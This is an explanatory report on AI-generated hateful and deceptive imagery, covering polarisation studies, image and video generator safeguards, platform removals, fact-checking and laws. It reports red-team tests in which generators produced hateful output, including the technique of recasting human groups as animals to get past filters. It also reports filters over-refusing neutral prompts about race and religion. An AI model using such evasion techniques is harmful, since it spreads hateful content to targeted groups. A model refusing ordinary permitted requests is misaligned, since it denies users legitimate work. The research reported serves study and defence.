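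How common people think such fakes are may matter more than how many they see. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) classed 5.9% of election-related images on social media as deepfakes. Most were harmless or unrelated to politics, and the harmful ones accounted for 0.1% of all views on X. If Canadians believed the campaign was full of fakes, they more likely got that idea from news coverage than from their own feeds. Warnings about AI could then cause more distrust than the AI content does, though the study did not survey voters.

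Affective polarisation is the most widely used measure of social division, and researchers have tested AI's effect on it mainly through conversations. It is usually scored as the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans talked with chatbots that posed as members of either party and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. Polarisation fell when the chatbot broke expectations, either by agreeing as a supposed opponent or by disagreeing as a supposed member of the participant's own party. In the second case, it fell mainly because participants felt less warm towards their own side, so a lower score does not always mean that people like their opponents more.

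The nearest test of synthetic propaganda is *Campaign Deepfakes and Affective Polarization* (2025), a survey experiment in India. Reading news about the other side's use of deepfakes did not polarise participants' attitudes towards coalitions, parties or leaders, but they did not watch the deepfakes themselves. Two experiments in autumn 2020, with 5,724 Americans in all, did show deepfakes but measured other outcomes. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the videos lowered opinions of the politician shown about as much as other fake news and traditional attack advertisements did. People also doubted scandals that reflected badly on their own party, whatever the evidence. A fake that convinces only a politician's opponents could therefore widen the gap between parties even if its average effect is small.

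Kelani and Lepadatu (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence, misinformation and political polarization*, analysed the content of deepfake propaganda from the 2024 American election. Content analysis can identify the propaganda's themes but not its effects on viewers. There do not seem to be any published experiments that measured people's affective polarisation after they saw hostile AI pictures or videos, or the fake crowds and raids.

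Such an experiment is feasible, because researchers have already altered people's own feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), software moved hostile partisan posts up or down the timelines of 1,256 X users, who had agreed to it, for ten days during the 2024 campaign. The users rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 in surveys and in questions that appeared between posts. Their ratings rose by about two points when they saw fewer hostile posts and fell by about two points when they saw more. The software sorted posts by hostility, regardless of whether a person or an AI had made them. With a reliable way to identify synthetic posts, researchers could use the same method to test whether an AI-made hostile post does more damage than an ordinary one.

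## What generators, platforms and laws do to limit it

A company can program its generator to refuse requests for hostile pictures, a platform can remove such pictures or show them to fewer people, and a law can require either to act. Refusal happens before a picture is made, so when it works, nobody has to label or check it.

### Refusals at the generator

Companies usually filter both the prompt and the finished output. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes how the company did this for Sora 2, a video generator released in September 2025 with its own social media app. Software checked each prompt before the generator ran, then checked the frames and sound transcript of the finished video. OpenAI also set stricter limits for users under 18 and filtered the app's feed. In OpenAI's own test, the check on finished videos caught 96.82% of extremist or hateful material and let through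 99.11% of harmless material.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, got much worse results. For ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, analysts tried 50 hateful or extremist prompts on four video tools between August and October 2025. Sora 2 refused 30 of them, Google's Veo 3 refused ten, a tool from the company Hedra refused two, and the older Sora refused none. ADL's headline figure, that the tools made videos at least 40% of the time, is the failure rate of the best tool. Across all four the rate was:

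> (20 + 40 + 48 + 50) ÷ 200 = 79%

OpenAI's 3% and ADL's 40% for Sora 2 can both be right because they measure different things. OpenAI made videos with a version of the model that refuses nothing, graded them against its own rules, and counted how many of the rule-breaking videos its filter stopped. ADL counted every prompt that led to a video, and some of its prompts used coded references that only people familiar with extremist groups would recognise. If OpenAI's graders missed such a reference in a video, that video did not count against the filter.

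Ekō, a campaign group, tested Sora 2 with teenage accounts and made 22 harmful videos, including racist caricatures (*OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content*, 2025). The safeguards for teenagers could therefore fail, but Ekō's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts needed to work out how often. Its finding about the feed is more serious, because the app recommended antisemitic and racist videos within minutes of sign-up to users who had not asked for them. Swindle's *Antisemitic AI-Generated Videos Flood OpenAI's New Sora 2 App* (2025) reported that one clip on the app about Jews and money had nearly 11,000 likes by 17 October.

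OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the developers' version. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and save computing power. The closure removed the tool that had refused most often in ADL's test, and its users could move to the others.

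Newer generators also make hateful pictures. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested the old propaganda technique of portraying a human group as animals or other non-human characters. It took scenes that two reviewers had both judged hateful and asked several leading image generators to render them with such characters. The generators returned a picture for 92.1% of 14,250 requests, and human reviewers judged 95.9% of those pictures hateful. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 was the strictest, but it still produced hateful pictures for 67% to 75% of requests, depending on the task. The reviewers had seen the original scenes with human subjects, which may have made the hostile meaning clearer to them than to someone scrolling through a feed.

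OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) again reports far better figures, for what is apparently the same generator inside ChatGPT. In standard mode, the generator made rule-breaking images for 22% of prompts that OpenAI had designed to provoke them. Filters caught 96.1% of those images, so for 99.1% of the prompts no rule-breaking image got through. These results combine violence, sexual content and OpenAI's other categories, with no separate figure for hate.

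Filters can be too strict as well as too lax. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) found that Google's Nano Banana 2, the image model of Gemini 3.1 Flash, returned nothing for 44.0% of prompts about race and 29.9% of those about religion, including a neutral one about how Bangladeshi society treats women. Chu and colleagues report that a model they call Gemini 3.1 Flash returned pictures for 97.6% of their text prompts, nearly all of them hateful. If it is the same model, its filter seems to react more to words for groups of people than to the meaning of the scene.

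Refusals also cover only the generators that companies control. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested five open models, which people can run on their own machines, including versions that users had altered to remove restrictions. Human reviewers judged 1,500 of the images, and 43.6% of those from prompts meant to produce harmful stereotypes were harmful.

The best evidence that a generator's safeguards can reduce what the public sees comes from Grok. The share of its images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell sharply after xAI restricted the tool in January 2026. Public anger may also have deterred some users, but the restrictions probably caused most of such an abrupt fall. Some of the demand may have moved to Grok's own app and website, which would still make far more explicit images, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).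 In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described WIRED tests in which ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked sexualised requests of a kind that Grok had fulfilled. The tests on racist and antisemitic material provide no comparable before-and-after figure, because they count refusals rather than viewers.

Companies also mark what their generators make. Sora's videos carried a moving watermark and hidden data about their origin, but copies often lose such marks. OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026) summarises a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok failed to recognise between 78% and 95% of Sora videos without the visible mark as AI-generated. But NewsGuard found that Gemini recognised all five pictures it was shown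 from Google's own generator, which adds an invisible mark. An invisible mark therefore helps only if someone checks for it with the right company's software.

### What platforms remove

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts. Its decision *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), issued on 23 April, covered two pictures from the summer of 2024 that were probably AI-made. One showed a giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing smaller Muslim men, with the time and place of a gathering in Newcastle. The other showed four Muslim men, one with a knife, running after a crying blond toddler in front of Parliament while a plane flew towards Big Ben.

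Facebook users reported both pictures. Meta's automated tools left them up, even after the users appealed. Meta's staff reviewed the pictures only after the Board had chosen the cases, and also found no violation. They argued that the first picture contained no threat or target, and that the second referred to the particular man whom people had falsely accused of the Southport murders.

The Board rejected both arguments. It held that the first picture, six days into the disorder, plainly called on people to continue the violence at a given time and place. It found that the second could not be about one man in Southport, because it showed four men chasing a boy in London and alluded to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The picture therefore accused Muslims in general of violent crime, which Meta's rules forbid.

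Meta's rules were written mainly for words. Since January 2025, its guidance to reviewers has allowed the claim that a group "kill", as a statement about behaviour, but still forbidden the claim that they are "killers". A picture of four men with a knife fits neither category, because the distinction depends on wording. The Oversight Board asked for criteria suited to images. In Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025), the company answered that it was assessing whether this was feasible, and it gave the same answer to three of the Board's four other recommendations.

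The ruling came more than eight months after the Newcastle gathering. One copy had fewer than 1,000 views and the other slightly more. The ruling matters for how Meta treats later pictures, but the company's June 2025 reply promised little.

Automated tools still miss many hateful images. Chu and colleagues gave 4,370 of their hateful pictures to five detectors. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, recognised 73.9%, and the others recognised between 28.0% and 67.7%. Two commercial moderation services had already failed to flag any of 30 hateful scenes with human subjects. A program that first turned the characters back into people did much better.

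Removal rates vary enormously. In India, platforms removed only one of the 187 reported posts in the collection by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate. In CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, by contrast, platforms had removed 63.5% of 307 posts. CyberWell's percentages are consistent with these counts:

| Platform | Posts (worked out from the percentages) | Removed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
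| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 115 | 77 | 67% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| All | 307 | 195 | 63.5% |

The figure for X rests on about 25 posts, so two more removals would have raised it to 28%, the same as YouTube's. CyberWell notes that its collection contains an unusual amount of violent content, which platforms police more strictly. The Indian collection covered three platforms but not TikTok, which removed the largest share of antisemitic posts. These differences do not easily explain the gap between 0.5% and 63.5%, which suggests that Muslims in India get less protection from the same companies' rules.

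A high removal rate can also prevent very little exposure. CyberWell's 307 posts drew over 30 million views, and some that glorified or incited violence had hundreds of thousands or millions before they came down. Suppose that a platform removes 88% of hostile posts, each after it has reached 80% of the people it would ever have reached:

> views prevented = 0.88 × (1 − 0.80) ≈ 18%

If the same platform acted when a post had reached only 20% of its audience, it would prevent about 70% of the views. Speed therefore matters nearly as much as the share of posts removed, but platforms and campaigners mostly publish the share.

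### Fact-checkers and user notes

Meta paid independent fact-checkers to rate posts in the United States until April 2025, and it still does so in other countries. During the 2024 UK riots, fact-checkers rated posts containing a false name for the Southport attacker. Meta then covered those posts with a label, stopped recommending them and moved them down the feeds of people who followed the accounts that posted them. Meta says it did this within hours of the posts appearing, but the Oversight Board didn't know what share of the false posts the fact-checkers had reviewed.

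Meta has replaced its American fact-checking programme with notes written by users, as on X. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports that users' notes appeared about 900 times in the first six months. Over a similar period, Meta put fact-checking warnings on about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union. The comparison exaggerates the difference in effort, because Meta's software copies one fact-check onto every matching post it finds, but the number of labelled posts matters more to someone scrolling through a feed.

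Notes are also slow. Research on X cited by Jahangir found that a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. On Facebook, a published note doesn't reduce how widely the post travels or how much its author earns. During the riots, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found a note on only one of 1,060 posts by five prominent accounts that had spread false information. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* quotes the British think tank Demos, which concluded that notes had "failed to mitigate" the false information behind the crisis.

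There is better evidence that fact-checking reduces exposure, though most of it comes from Meta. The company says that 95% of people who see one of its warnings on a post do not click through to view it. Some of them would have scrolled past anyway, and the figure covers false content of every kind and on every subject. Neither system works well for hostile images that make no factual claim.

### What the law requires

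In the European Union, the AI Act's transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers of generators must mark their output so that software can recognise it, although negotiators agreed to give generators already on the market a few more months. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must say that it is artificial. The EU defines deepfakes broadly, so this rule covers a party that publishes a realistic picture of an invented migrant boat. It does not cover a person who makes such a picture at home for fun, or an obvious cartoon. Experiments suggest that an "AI-generated" label does little to weaken a message that viewers already agree with.

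The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to fundamental rights and public debate, and to take steps to reduce them, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Since July 2025, a code of conduct on disinformation has also served as a benchmark for compliance, with yearly independent audits. Platforms sign up to the code voluntarily, and according to Jahangir they have cut the number of measures they commit to by about 31% since 2022. Europe's fact-checkers argue that user notes would not count as an equivalent safeguard under the Act.

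Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children, but it contains nothing on identifying AI-made material. A minister told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Act covered generative AI, but the regulator, Ofcom, said the legal position on chatbots was "not entirely clear". The committee also found little evidence that the Act would have made a difference in the summer of 2024 had it been fully in force.

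The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for a law requiring AI companies to assess the risks of their generators, report them to Ofcom and attach labels that users cannot remove. In a response the committee published in October 2025, the government rejected new legislation, saying the Online Safety Act already applied. *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), by the London law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that ministers agreed only to keep the advertising money behind false content "under review". In February 2026, after the Grok episode, the government said it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. That change would not affect most of the pictures in this debate, which are lawful even when hostile.

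India amended its internet rules in February 2026, five months after the Center for the Study of Organized Hate criticised them for not covering AI-made images. Platforms must now label synthetic content prominently and remove material within three hours of an order from a court or the government, down from 36. The largest platforms must also ask users to declare synthetic content. A label does not make a picture of Muslims as snakes less hateful, and the shorter deadline could speed up the removal of such pictures only if the authorities choose to act on them.

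Laws on intimate deepfakes go further, because a particular victim can complain. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain already punished sharing such images, and since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create one of an adult or ask someone else to. EU countries have until June 2027 to make sharing manipulated intimate images a crime, and in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that produce them.

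These rules are too new for anyone to have measured much of their effect. In the ten-country survey, 2.2% of people reported deepfake pornography of themselves, and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate infers that existing laws are an insufficient deterrent. But nobody can tell from such a survey how much the laws deter without an estimate of how many victims there would have been without them. The best evidence that a law on platforms can reduce harm is older and does not involve AI. After Germany threatened platforms with fines in 2017, hate crimes against refugees fell slightly more in towns with many far-right Facebook users than elsewhere.

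### Satire, lawful opinion and wrong removals

People who object to these measures on free speech grounds are often defending speech that isn't hateful, such as political satire. Much of that satire depicts invented, unflattering scenes, which people who can't draw can now make with generators. In 2024 a man who had made an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video sued over a new California law against deceptive election deepfakes, and a federal judge blocked most of the law because it probably violated the right to free speech. The EU's law is less strict and lets makers of evidently satirical works disclose their use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

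People also use satire as an excuse for hateful posts. CyberWell found that the antisemitic posts that stayed online often relied on humour, coded language or tags such as "#satire". Platforms can't exempt every post with such a tag, because anybody can add one, but ignoring the tags would catch genuine satirists. Somebody therefore has to look at the picture and its context, which takes time and trained staff that few platforms will pay for at the scale of a feed.

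Lawful opinion is a harder case. Many people want less immigration, and a picture of a crowded boat is one way to argue for it. The Oversight Board says that free expression is particularly valuable on matters of public concern, and in an earlier case it protected a politician's controversial post about demographic change. It supports removal only if the rule is clear, the rule serves a legitimate aim such as protecting the rights of others, and no less intrusive measure would work. The two riot pictures met this test because violence was under way and likely to spread. In a quiet month, removing the toddler picture might have been harder to justify under the last condition.

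The Board's members do not always agree on which speech to allow. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* describes extensive dissents in other cases published the same day as the riot decisions, which were unanimous. MPs on the British committee wanted platforms to show fact-checked falsehoods to fewer people, but they also wrote that neither governments nor companies should be arbiters of truth. They had heard complaints that a government unit set up to track disinformation had monitored lawful political speech, and they asked Parliament to oversee the unit.

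Wrong removals would be a problem even if everyone agreed on the rules. Suppose that users ask a generator for a million videos, of which 1,000 are hateful, and that its filter performs as well as OpenAI reported for Sora 2:

> hateful videos blocked = 1,000 × 0.9682 ≈ 968
>
> harmless videos blocked = 999,000 × 0.0089 ≈ 8,900

The filter would block about nine harmless videos for every hateful one. The real ratio should be lower, because most ordinary requests are probably easier to recognize as harmless than those in OpenAI's test. The wrongful blocks would affect some people more than others. *TIDIER* (2026), which presents a method for repairing hateful prompts, warns that suppressing too much can harm the groups a filter is meant to protect. When Nano Banana 2 returns no image for a prompt about race, the user may be a teacher preparing a lesson on racism.

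Those who favour stronger action have two good replies. The first is that abuse also silences people, such as the women journalists who told UNESCO's researchers that they had censored themselves online. The second is that a platform can stop recommending a post, or stop paying its author, without deleting it, so the account's followers can still see it. Demotion restricts a speaker less than removal does and directly reduces a post's reach. But it is harder to appeal, because the author can't tell a demoted post from one that nobody liked.
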